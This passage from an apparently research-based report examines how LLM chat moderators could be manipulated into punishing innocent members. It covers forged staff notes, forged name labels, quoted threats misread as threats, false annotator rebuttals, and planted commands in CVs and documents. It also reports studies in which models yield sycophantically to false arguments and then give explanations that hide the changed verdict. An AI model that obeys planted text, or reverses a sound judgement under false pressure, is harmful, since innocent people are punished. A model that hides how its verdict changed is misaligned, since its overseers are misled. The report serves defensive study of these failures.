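A flaw in X's group chats would have allowed something similar on a smaller scale. In December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that a security researcher known as SELO had demonstrated how to reply to a message that never existed, so that everyone in the chat would see a person quoted as saying something they never said. An engineering lead at X wrote that the team was treating the flaw as a top priority. With this flaw, an invented quotation could appear in the platform's own formatting, but there is no sign that anyone lost an account over one.

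The nearest thing on record to an attack on moderation by an LLM is a flaw in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can also time out, kick or ban members of a Discord server if its owner permits it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27484* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, explains that OpenClaw decided whether someone was entitled to request these penalties by checking identity details in the request, which the requester could fake, instead of the sender's identity as the running system knew it. An ordinary member could therefore pose as an administrator and ask for another member's ban. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in February 2026. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-27484* reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists the flaw's exploitation as "none".

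An attacker using that flaw would not have needed to make the target look guilty, because OpenClaw would have treated the ban request as an administrator's order and carried it out. Getting a target banned through planted text is harder, because the text has to change the model's assessment of the target.

A successful attack on an LLM moderator might never become public. The victim usually sees only the penalty. Seuros could not find out which of his messages Discord objected to, and a member of a small server may not know that a model made the decision. The operator may have the model's input and answer, but has little reason to publish them, and many bots probably don't keep them for long. Even with those records, a wrongful flag against Ben would look like an ordinary model error unless the operator worked out whether Cal's message caused it, for example by running the case again without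 that message, and whether Cal had meant it to.

Scale also affects which incidents become public. Journalists noticed Discord's image bug because it hit thousands of accounts, and the flaws in X and OpenClaw came out because people look for such flaws and report them. A ten-minute timeout in a Scrabble server attracts neither journalists nor security researchers. Incident databases only partly fill this gap because they use "AI moderation" loosely. The OECD's entry applies the term to image matching, so a search there finds cases with no language model involved, and other databases may well file an LLM's mistake as a software bug.

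It is also possible that these attacks are still rare. LLM moderators are new, and some, like GlemNL's bot, can only issue warnings, so an attacker has little to gain. Mass reporting and lying to a human moderator are older methods that don't require knowing how a model reads a chat log. If rarity explains the lack of documented cases, cases should appear as communities give LLMs the power to ban.

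## Why do language models lose track of who said what?

Most of Cal's ways of framing Ben depend on the model misjudging whose words it is reading. Researchers have studied such mistakes in experiments, though mostly with web-browsing agents and simulated group chats. A model can mistake a member's text for the operator's, credit one member's words to another, or treat somebody who repeats a threat as the person making it.

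One message could cause any of these errors. Suppose Cal writes in message 6 that staff have confirmed Ben wrote "I'm coming to your house". A model could accept the confirmation as genuine, record the threat as something Ben posted in the channel, or flag Cal for threatening someone. The log shows only that Cal made an unverified claim about Ben.

### Mistaking chat for the operator's words

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge where text came from largely by how it sounds. They call the resulting error role confusion. For example, a command hidden in a web page may read like something a user would type, and the model then processes it as if the user had typed it.

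A model's behaviour can't establish this on its own, because a model that obeys a planted command may have recognised the source and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. As a model reads, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses this list to predict something about the token. Ye and colleagues' role probes predict which of five kinds of role tags surround the token: system prompt, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer or tool output. A token's "Userness" is the probability the probe assigns to user tags, written P(user | h), where h is the token's list of numbers.

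Ye and colleagues trained the probes on passages of web text, wrapping each one in all five kinds of tags in turn. Since the wording was identical, a probe could tell the copies apart only by the tags' effect on the model's internal activations. Had they used ordinary conversations, where users mostly ask questions and models mostly explain things, a probe could have scored well just by recognising questions.

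The researchers then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its tags. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation in user tags. The researchers repeated the test on 200 real conversations with four models. User-style text inside tool tags still scored 76 to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output. In one model, changing the tags lowered the user score only from 88% to 85%.

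Text that simply states its source can also change who a model takes the speaker to be. The researchers wrote 212 templates around a single command to upload a private file, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, which were the same in every template. Templates stating that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 hijacking attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

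A template that raises Userness might be more persuasive for some other reason, so the correlation doesn't prove that role confusion caused the hijackings. However, the pattern also held among templates that all claimed to come from the user. A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

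The probes covered four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish sources better. Imitating private reasoning also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so the weakness is not confined to small open models, but GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may behave differently. None of the experiments asked a model to judge other people's conduct, as a moderator does.

Cal's fake staff note would exploit the same weakness. Some bots put the transcript and the operator's request to check it under the same user tag, so the model can tell Cal's note from that request only by wording and layout. Even if the operator keeps its own text under a separate tag, the model may give the note more authority because it sounds official.

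In the probes, text registered less strongly as part of the system prompt the later it appeared in the input, and adding system tags made no difference. This counts against Cal, because a note near the end of a transcript should have trouble passing for part of the system prompt. But the same effect could weaken the operator's genuine rules if the system prompt is long.

Ye and colleagues did not test members' names, but their results suggest that names are at least as easy to forge as role tags. If style and plain statements can override role tags, which developers train models to follow, they can probably override names, which are only ordinary text in the transcript. A name label is itself a plain statement of who wrote a message, so a model would presumably accept a forged label for the same reason that it relies on an honest one.

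Models may be better at following names than tags, because they have read huge numbers of scripts, interviews and chat logs. That would help with a genuine transcript, but much less with a forged entry that has the right layout, because following the false label is what causes the error.

In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki tested how much models trust a single line of plain text about a speaker. Two characters shared a virtual room with an AI agent, which had to decide whether each remark was meant for it. In some conditions, the prompt included a line giving the direction the speaker faced. On ambiguous remarks, a correct line raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen 3.6 from 56% to 99.5%, and a misleading one lowered it from 55% to 9%. Warning the model that the direction might be misleading helped only modestly.

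The researchers had worded those remarks so that they didn't reveal the speaker, which left the model little else to go on. The model was also fairly small. But such remarks are common in chat. Anybody in the Scrabble log could have written "You're next", and only the label shows that Ben did.

### Crediting words to the wrong member

Speaker attribution means working out who said what. Current models probably do this well when the transcript is short, each message shows its sender's name, and nobody has tampered with the text. Problems start when the relevant messages are far apart, or when software has replaced the messages with notes.

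In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026), Hu, Chen and colleagues generated a year of workplace group chats for each of five projects, about a million tokens per project. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read a project's entire history and answered questions about it. It got 97.65% right when the answer was a single fact, such as which link a named colleague had posted as the final version of a document. It got only 26.51% right when it had to follow one person across several chats, for example to find out what the person responsible for one task did next. That rose to 88.37% when the researchers gave it only the relevant messages.

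Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding and connecting the scattered messages. Across all the systems tested, accuracy fell from 54.5% on questions involving one group chat to 19.7% on those involving three. The chat members were invented office workers with well-defined jobs, and a hobby server with changing nicknames may well be harder.

Keeping track of who said what is easier for a model moderating 25 messages than for one summarizing Ben's year across several channels. In the longer task, the operator might ask whether the person who quarrelled with Ana in March has threatened anyone since. The model must work out who quarrelled with her, then find that person's later messages. If it gets the first step wrong, it will search the wrong member's posts.

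Tests on newer models don't show how often they name the wrong speaker. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-terra on 80,299 messages from 50 real Chinese group chats. Given the full history, a model scored 0.57 out of 1 for recalling facts and 0.43 for using them in a reply to the group. These scores don't distinguish misattribution from other errors.

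In the same test, the score for using facts with the full history was 0.51 when a request depended on one earlier statement, but 0.30 when it depended on a statement that somebody had since revised. If Cal writes that Ben threatened him and admits an hour later that he was joking, a model summarising the week might keep the accusation and miss the retraction.

#### How notes lose the speaker

Many AI assistants rely on memory software instead of rereading old messages. The software extracts facts from the chat, stores them, and later gives the model only those that seem relevant. Operators who want long histories may use something similar to avoid paying to process every message. Owolabi examined how this affects attribution in *SocialMemBench* (2026), using simulated chats among groups of 4 to 30 people. The test included 80 multiple-choice questions about who had expressed a particular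 view, when at least two members might plausibly have done so.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 on these questions when it had the full log, but between 0.25 and 0.46 with four widely used memory systems. Owolabi explains that some of the systems turn "Sarah said X about Mike" into a fact about Sarah, or about the group. In the Scrabble log, Cal's remark that Ben hasn't beaten anyone since March could become a note that Cal hasn't. If Ana complained that Ben was threatening people, the note might link Ana to the threats.

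Filing each fact under the person it described raised the score to 0.78. Searching the original messages did about as well, at 0.82, because they still carried the speakers' names. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, chosen partly so that a stronger model's reasoning wouldn't hide the memory systems' faults, but even a better model can't recover a name that the software has discarded.

Filing facts by subject works well for a personal assistant but is risky for a moderator, because if Cal lies about Ben, the lie goes into Ben's file. The software in Owolabi's test kept the speaker's name with each fact, but an operator who showed the model only the facts would have given it a list of accusations against Ben without the accusers' names.

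Zheng, Tang and colleagues avoid this in *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) by recording the source and the subject of each claim separately. "Alice believes that Bob has agreed" has Alice as its source and Bob as its subject, and the software keeps a link to the original message. In moderation, the record of Cal's story would list Cal as the source and Ben as the subject, so the model could treat the story as an allegation. The system scored higher than several popular memory systems on three tests of group chat. But with GPT-5.6-luna, a recent OpenAI model, the system scored 64% on Owolabi's full set of questions, while the same model scored 71% when it read the whole conversation. If the log fits into the model's input, the original messages seem to be the better evidence.

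Notes that omit the speaker can also lose the meaning of a message. Yang, Lai and colleagues point out in *GroupMemBench* (2026) that the same words may call for different conclusions depending on who wrote them. "One more joke like that and you're out" is a moderator's warning if the owner of the Scrabble server writes it, but it may be a bluff or the start of a quarrel if Cal writes it to Ben. The best memory system in their test answered only 46% of the questions correctly, but the researchers had discarded every question that a simpler search system could answer, so the figure understates how well such systems would do on ordinary questions.

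#### When the model has no names at all

In *AFA* (2026), Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues tested how a shared voice assistant responds when nothing shows who is speaking. They used 300 questions from 15 pairs of invented users, alternating between the two users in each pair. When GPT-4o received the questions in a single mixed history with no sign of who was asking, 35.7% of its replies leaned towards the right user's profile rather than the other's. When the system identified each user and gave the model that person's own history and profile, the share rose to 61.3%.

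When users weren't identified, the model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A rock fan who asked about clothes got advice about pastel hair because the other user had been talking about dyeing hers for Easter. The improvement didn't come only from separating the histories, since the better condition also supplied profiles. The test also scored whether replies suited the user and didn't ask the model who had said what. The study is mostly useful to moderators as evidence against leaving names out. A bot that sent the model the Scrabble chat as six unlabelled messages would leave it to guess whether Ana, Ben or Cal had written "You're next".

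*HEAR Who Said What* (2026) reports that leading speech models neglect the sound of speakers' voices when they can identify them from what they say. Text models may similarly neglect names in favor of content, though the study doesn't test that. If they do, Ben's harmless boast, "I'm going to destroy you tonight", would make a threat that Cal forges in the same style more convincing.

### Mistaking a quotation for a threat

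Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A member who writes "I'll hurt you" in anger uses a threat, while a member who writes "he told me 'I'll hurt you'" mentions one. People mention abuse when they report it, object to it or ask what somebody meant. A model that misses the difference can correctly identify who wrote a message and still accuse the wrong person.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues measured this mistake in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). Counterspeech challenges hateful or false statements and often repeats some of their wording. The researchers paired counterspeech replies with the original statements and asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite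 mistake in only about 4% of the original statements, so its errors mostly affected the people objecting to them.

They then asked the models directly whether the texts were hateful or misinformative. GPT-4 labeled 9% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10% of the replies to misinformation as misinformative. It misjudged 16% of the replies where it had failed to tell use from mention and 5% of those where it had succeeded. Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, misjudged the toxicity of 20% of the replies to hate speech.

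Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. The models are also old now, and the best current ones probably do better. But cheap models process a lot of chat, and models still sometimes judge by surface features. For example, Yue and Vance measured a bias in Claude Haiku against harmless comments full of "you", a word that quoted threats usually contain.

In the 2024 study, experts, recruited volunteers and social media users wrote replies arguing against harmful claims. A victim's report is a harder case in some respects because it tends to be short and written in distress, often has no quotation marks, and may contain little besides the threat itself.

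#### How a victim becomes the accused

Suppose Cal sends Ana a private message saying "I know which bus you take". Ana posts in the Scrabble channel, "Cal just sent me I know which bus you take, can someone do something". A moderator that judges each message alone reads a threat from Ana's account. If it flags her, the bot may delete the post and put her in a timeout. Other members then don't see her warning, and she can't repeat it. Cal's private message never reaches the moderator, so he receives no penalty.

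As with baiting, checking the raw log would not clear her, because her account did post those words. Somebody has to read the whole sentence and understand that she is reporting them.

A batch moderator is more likely to attribute the threat correctly if others respond with sympathy or ask Cal to explain himself. But the surrounding messages may not help if the abuse happened elsewhere, or if Cal posted it in the channel and deleted it after Ana quoted it. He could also get a friend to ask her what he had said. The question would look like concern, and her honest answer would contain the threat. Cal doesn't need to know the prompt or the transcript's layout to do this, and he may not even have planned it.

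The error accumulates in members' histories. A member who often reports abuse, or argues with people who post it, will have a history full of offensive phrases. A model that reads these phrases without the original posts could quote them accurately as evidence that the member makes threats. The members most at risk are those who receive the most abuse, which is why Gligorić and colleagues warn that such errors silence people who already suffer from harmful language.

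The operator can't exempt everything in quotation marks, because Cal could then put his own threats inside them. Someone can also quote a threat and endorse it by adding that it was well deserved. The model has to judge what the writer means by repeating the words, which may require the earlier message and some knowledge of how the two people get on. If the operator tells it to be more lenient towards quotation, it will probably accuse fewer victims but miss more real threats.

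## How far can a false argument change a correct verdict?

A moderator that correctly judges a boast or a victim's report harmless may have to judge it again when someone objects to the verdict. Lu and colleagues tested this with fabricated reviewer comments on single posts, and their study provides the most direct evidence on smearing.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers used two collections of English posts that people had already labelled. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains 44,671 social media posts involving stereotypes and social biases. The Implicit Hate Corpus contains 19,133 posts and focuses on implied hatred, so the right verdict often depends on context. Every post counted as either "hateful" or "normal".

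A model first read a post with a short definition of hateful text and labeled the post "hateful" or "normal". It then received a new prompt containing the post, its first answer and a comment that supposedly came from a trained human annotator. The comment always argued for the wrong label, either calling a harmless post hateful or calling a hateful post normal, which the researchers call whitewashing. The model then answered again.

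The annotator's comment took one of four forms. A flat contradiction gave only the annotator's label. A shifted rule first set out a different standard, written by linguists for the experiment. In the smearing version, a text counted as hateful if it could reasonably reinforce prejudice, even without an explicit insult. A false rationale argued that this particular post was hateful, for example by claiming to find coded hostility in it. GPT-5.1 wrote the rationales, and people checked that each was relevant and seemed plausible. The fourth form combined the shifted rule with the false rationale.

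Suppose a model has judged Ben's message "You're next" harmless. An attacker using a flat contradiction would write that a reviewer considers the message a threat. One using a shifted rule would add that any message that might frighten somebody is a threat, whatever the writer meant. One using a false rationale would claim that Ben was referring to something he once did to a former member.

Rationales and shifted rules tended to work on different posts. Lu and colleagues read a sample of posts on which only one of the two had succeeded. Rationales worked on short or ambiguous posts by supplying a meaning that the text left open. One led GPT-5.1 to classify "still a white supremacist" as promoting white supremacy, although the post leaves unclear whom it describes and what the writer thinks of them. Shifted rules worked on posts that mentioned a hateful group or idea. One led Gemini 2.5 to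 flag a sarcastic remark that criticised a politician's attitude to the Ku Klux Klan. Such posts resemble the counterspeech that models sometimes misclassify even when nobody challenges their verdict.

### How often the models gave in

The main test covered GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. A supplementary test added Claude 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of implicit-hate posts that each model judged correctly before and after the combined objection.

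| Model | Harmless posts, before | Harmless posts, after | Hateful posts, before | Hateful posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.8 | 44.9 | 75.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.9 | 24.0 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.8 | 2.0 | 93.6 | 57.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 70.6 | 15.1 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 77.6 | 21.8 | 71.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3 | 2.9 | 88.2 | 0.7 |

For the four main models, accuracy fell by an average of 69.7% on harmless posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. These are relative declines, so a fall from 50% to 25% would count as a 50% decline. In absolute terms, the four models judged 62.5% of harmless posts correctly before the objection and 21.5% afterwards. Qwen3-8B called 64% of harmless posts hateful before any objection, and this low starting accuracy makes it look especially vulnerable in relative terms.

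The lean towards "hateful" was common but not universal. On the social-bias posts, the combined objection damaged GPT-5.1's verdicts on hateful posts slightly more than its verdicts on harmless ones. On both collections, Llama-3.1-8B was easier to talk into clearing hateful posts than into condemning harmless ones. But it also abandoned nearly all its correct verdicts on harmless posts, seemingly because it adopted whatever the annotator said, so it would not be a safe choice for protecting innocent members.

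Models that were accurate on ordinary posts did not reliably resist false arguments. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 initially classified 84% and 85% of the social-bias posts correctly. When each faced the objection that worked best on it, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 24.5% and Gemini 2.5's by 48.5%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 9-billion-parameter model was the most accurate before the combined objection and the least accurate after it. The 2-billion-parameter model appeared more resistant only because it called almost everything hateful, classifying just 5% of the harmless posts correctly.

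High confidence did not protect a verdict either. On the harmless implicit-hate posts that Qwen3-8B first judged correctly, its average probability for the correct label fell from 97% to 5.5% after the combined objection. Letting the model reconsider only its less certain verdicts would be safer than trusting a confident verdict to survive an objection.

A moderator who reads a model's explanation may not learn that an objection changed the verdict. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final verdicts. After a shifted rule, 34% of its explanations for implicit-hate posts reinterpreted the post and cited evidence in it for the annotator's label, without mentioning any change of mind. Only 8% said that the verdict had changed.

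Honest comments also changed the models' verdicts. When the annotator argued for the correct label with a suitable rule and rationale, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the social-bias posts rose from 76% to 97%. When the annotator argued for the wrong label in the same format, accuracy fell to 22%. The model apparently relied much more on the annotator's conclusion than on whether the argument was sound. This helps when every reviewer is honest and competent, but it could also help a dishonest reviewer get an innocent member banned.

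### Asking the model to reconsider again

The researchers continued the exchange with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B after each had reconsidered once. If the annotator's first message had shifted the rule, the second added a false rationale, and if the first had given a false rationale, the second shifted the rule. The second message cut accuracy by a further 18% for GPT-5.1 and 30% for Qwen3-8B on average, so a model that keeps its verdict after one false objection may still change it after another. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell more when the shifted rule came first, and GPT-5.1's fell more when the false rationale did.

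In another version, the follow-up message asked the model to reconsider without arguing for either label. This did not restore the original verdicts. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by another 9 to 14%, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which was already low, changed by no more than 5.5%. The false comment was still in the conversation when the models reconsidered.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a similar pattern in question answering. Models dropped correct answers when challenged without any argument, but neither these challenges nor asking again corrected their wrong answers. A bot that follows every verdict with "are you sure?" could therefore make more mistakes than one that asks for a verdict only once.

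### Defences and their side effects

Lu and colleagues tried three lightweight defences against the combined objection, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B. One defence added a counter-opinion before the false comment. It was another annotator's comment in the same format, and it supported the model's original verdict with its own rule and rationale.

This defence raised Gemma4-E4B's overall accuracy on the social-bias posts from 47% to 61%, but almost all the improvement came from hateful posts, on which both models now scored about 99%. On harmless posts, Qwen3-8B gained only about one point, while Gemma4-E4B fell from 30% to 24% on the social-bias posts and from 16% to 12% on the implicit-hate posts. When the two annotators disagreed, the models nearly always chose "hateful". An operator who looked only at Gemma4-E4B's overall accuracy would adopt a defence that gets more innocent members flagged.

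The researchers applied the other two defences after the model had given its revised verdict. In one, they told it to ignore the annotator's opinion and decide from the post and the original definition alone. On harmless social-bias posts, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 6.4% to 47.0%, still well below its original 66.6%. Gemma4-E4B's accuracy rose only from 30.4% to 34.3%, compared with 91.5% originally.

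The remaining instruction told the model to check its label again and ignore any instructions in the annotator's comment. It raised Qwen3-8B to only 21.1% on the same posts. Such warnings are meant to counter prompt injection and offer little help against a false rationale, which need not contain an instruction.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma model on examples of judging a post again after an objection. The combined objection cut accuracy on harmless posts by an average of 92.5% before training and 4.3% after. Trained Qwen3-8B got 80.6% of harmless social-bias posts right after the objection, more than the untrained version did with no objection.

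Many volunteer communities rent a model and lack the data and skill to train one. The reported test used only the combined false objection, so it is also unclear how the trained models would handle an unfamiliar style of argument or whether they still accept honest corrections.

A model that resists false arguments can become worse at accepting true ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models on factual questions. Each model answered alone, then again after reading that several other models all preferred a different answer. They tried six methods meant to help models keep correct answers, and also measured how often the models accepted a correct answer from the others.

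With one exception, methods that preserved more correct answers led to fewer honest corrections, and vice versa. The strongest published method preserved 7.9 percentage points more correct answers on a broad knowledge test but reduced honest corrections by 15.3 points. The exception, asking the model to reason step by step before answering, improved both measures, but only on questions whose answers the model could work out for itself.

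In a chat, an honest correction often protects the innocent member. If Ana explains that Ben was talking about Scrabble, a moderator that has learned to disregard members' claims may disregard hers along with Cal's.

### Why models yield to rebuttals

Lu and colleagues' results fit a wider pattern: language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) examined when this happens, using multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. They showed one model the other's argument in two ways. In a conversation, the model gave its answer and a user then replied with the opposing argument. In a side-by-side comparison, the model saw both answers at once and picked the one it judged better.

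Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in conversation than when they compared the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up a correct answer 23.5% of the time in conversation and 13.4% of the time in the comparison. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. The content was the same, so the difference came from presenting it as a user's challenge to the model's earlier answer.

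A user who merely asserted that a particular answer was right changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time, counting cases in which the models had been wrong at first. A user who gave a full argument in formal language did so 56.1% of the time.

The effect of a false argument also depends on the subject. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until models had answered correctly, then showed them a coherent argument for a wrong option, without social pressure. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%, so the two ranked in the same order as in the smearing experiment. Averaged over the seven models and all versions of the test, answers changed 81% of the time on moral disputes and 21% of the time on elementary mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct where the answer depends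 on interpretation. Deciding whether "You're next" is a threat depends on interpretation too, which makes it more like a moral dispute than a mathematics problem.

#### Newer models as judges

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, as judges of toxicity, safety and other matters. After each verdict, a scripted message expressed doubt, argued for the opposite verdict, claimed expert authority or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. The false claim about reviewers had the strongest immediate effect, overturning about 27% of verdicts. When another LLM wrote new arguments for ten turns, about half of the verdicts had changed by the end. On tasks with a known right answer, 56% to 63% of the changes after scripted messages made the verdict worse, as did 70% of the changes after the other LLM's arguments.

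The answer format affected the direction of these changes. Judges choosing between two verdicts moved mostly towards the restrictive one, such as "toxic", while judges using a five-point scale moved mostly towards the permissive end. Lu and colleagues required a one-word verdict, which may partly explain why smearing swayed most of their models more easily. A scale would not fully protect a moderator, since the invented consensus still moved 22% of scores by two or more points on the first attempt.

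The Meta researchers chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one safety collection, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted messages was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the persuading LLM did about as well as it had on the borderline items. Most chat messages are not borderline, but people are more likely to dispute the ones that are.

The newest models differ greatly from one another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven commercial models whether the narrators of 240 short stories had done something wrong. A user then disagreed in one sentence. The researchers also repeated each exchange without that sentence to see how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

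A fairly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was initially most divided, the increase was 92 points. The opposing opinion did not shift Claude Opus 5's verdicts, even on stories where it was uncertain. A newer model can therefore be much safer, but an operator would have to test the particular model rather than rely on its release date. The commercial models in the smearing experiment are all from 2025, so its figures probably overstate the risk with a model like Opus 5.

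### How much of this applies to chat?

The smearing experiment applies most directly to appeals and report queues, where the model has already judged a message and someone then gives it a reason to change the verdict. It applies less directly to a bot that reads a batch of chat, because Cal is another member and not a reviewer.

Kumar and Chopra's (2026) results in *Authority Bias in Language Models* suggest that ordinary members would have a smaller effect. They gave models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note cited a "verified source", seven of eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of the answers they otherwise got right. The same wrong answer had less effect on most of the models when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. Lu and colleagues' "trained human annotator" sounds more like the verified source. Cal's message would carry less weight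 under his own name, unless he made it look like a staff note or the operator's code passed his report to the model as a reviewer's finding.

A batch moderator also has not yet reached a verdict when it first reads Cal's accusation. It sees the accusation, Ben's boasts and Ana's teasing together, much as the models in Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparison saw both answers at once. Those models made fewer mistakes but still made many.

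Other differences favour Cal. Lu and colleagues' false annotators misread a post that the model could check, whereas Cal can lie about something that happened outside the log. Hussain and Nielbo found that a single wrong peer reversed 11% of correct answers on the broad knowledge test and 43% on a test of factual recall, where reasoning is little help. Judging accusations about private messages is more like factual recall, except that the model has no stored facts about them to draw on.

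Cal's friends could add to the pressure. The 11% rose to 23% when four peers agreed on the wrong answer. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, reports after the third did not make the two small models steadily more likely to accept the claim, so a couple of friends may be enough.

It is less clear whether Ben's friends could rescue him. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, one peer who gave the correct answer cut the damage done by a wrong majority from 23% to 15%. In the smearing experiment, a comment defending the harmless verdict hardly helped and sometimes made things worse. The smearing result seems the better guide for moderation, because "hateful" is the more cautious verdict, while a wrong answer to a factual question usually isn't the more cautious choice. If Ana's defence makes the chat look like a serious quarrel, the moderator may be more likely to flag somebody.

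Some fake-news detectors read the public's comments on a story as well as the story itself, so research on them is closer to the chat setting. *CogniDir* (2025) describes attacks on such detectors with malicious comments, and a way to train the detectors to resist. According to the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), attackers can also mislead detectors by inserting selected comments that real users wrote. Cal could do something similar without lying, by reposting Ben's two most aggressive boasts and leaving out the game they were about.

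## How well do planted commands and trigger text work?

Planted text can also change a model's verdict without giving a false argument for it. A planted command tells the model which verdict to return, as when Cal orders the moderator to flag Ben. Trigger text makes a safety filter treat harmless material as dangerous, and it may be a few words that mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers have tested both in many settings, but rarely where the attacker wants to harm a particular third person.

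### Commands to a model that gives marks

Companies and researchers often use LLMs as judges, for example to grade essays or to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Whoever writes the text benefits from a good mark and can include a message to the judge in it.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that tested four kinds of attack on five models. On average, planted text succeeded 50 to 68% of the time against open models and 27 to 44% of the time against models like GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. A plain order to the judge worked better than an attack that flooded it with complicated words. Text that worked on one open model also worked on another 50 to 63% of the time, so an attacker can practise on a model he runs himself. The survey also cites a benchmark in which changing only the template of the judge's prompt shifted robustness by up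 to 40 percentage points, so two communities using the same model could face quite different risks.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives almost the same transfer rates and may be reporting the same experiment. It also reports that attacks on the system prompt worked considerably better than attacks through the content under review. Cal can only use the second kind. Having several different models vote helped, but one attack still succeeded 39% of the time against three judges, 27% against five and 19% against seven. Few volunteer communities would pay for seven models to read every batch of chat.

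Small models can be very easy to command. *LongPIBench* (2026) tests models on long inputs that contain planted text. One model reviewing papers gave the attacker's desired result 3% of the time with no attack and 100% of the time with each of six simple attacks. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model summarised email, planted text that posed as an authority worked 79% of the time, and the other five attacks worked 34% to 41% of the time.

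### Planted text in CVs

Hiring is closer to moderation, because the verdict is about a person. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who work at the job site Indeed, report in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* that some applicants on the site had hidden commands to AI systems in their CVs. In every case they identified, the commands were in tiny white letters that a recruiter would not see.

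One study tested planted text on LLMs that score each CV from 0 to 4 on each of the employer's criteria, where 0 means the CV contains no evidence that the applicant meets the criterion. The researchers used 50 pairs of applicants and jobs, with 485 criteria in total. In each experiment, they inserted one of ten planted texts into every CV, three times in a row. They counted an attack as successful if the share of zeros fell by a statistically significant amount. Combining the ten texts with five OpenAI models, twelve prompt designs and two output formats gave 1,200 experiments.

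Attacks succeeded in 52.1% of the experiments with gpt-4.1-mini, 48.7% with gpt-4.1-nano, 20.8% with o3-mini, 9.6% with gpt-4.1 and 0.8% with o4-mini. Each experiment compared the scores of the whole group, so these figures don't give the chance that one applicant would benefit. Text that helped only a few applicants could count as a failure.

The most effective text claimed that the company's chief executive had already approved the candidate. It worked in 46.7% of its experiments, compared with 16.7% for a plain order and between 8% and 31% for appeals to pity. Cal's fake staff note makes the same kind of claim.

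With the best prompt for each model, every model except gpt-4.1-nano resisted all ten texts. The best prompt design overall warned the model, beside the CV, that the applicant was trying to manipulate it. Akdemir and Levy did not measure whether their defences made the other scores less accurate. This gap matters more in moderation, where telling the model that a message's author is dishonest could itself make an innocent member look guilty.

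A larger experiment on business documents also found that planting false information worked better than planting commands. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that planted text succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials on tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. Attacks that falsified information succeeded in 74 to 97% of trials, depending on the task, compared with 36 to 58% for attacks that tried to override the model's instructions.

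### Commands hidden in documents

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a single instruction in the middle of an ordinary Word document, uploaded it to seven commercial chatbots through their normal websites, and asked for a summary. The instruction told the chatbot to refuse the task, output an unrelated sentence, send the user to another website, or call the document outdated and mostly useless even if it seemed well written. This last command asked for the opposite of the praise the attacker wanted in the CV study.

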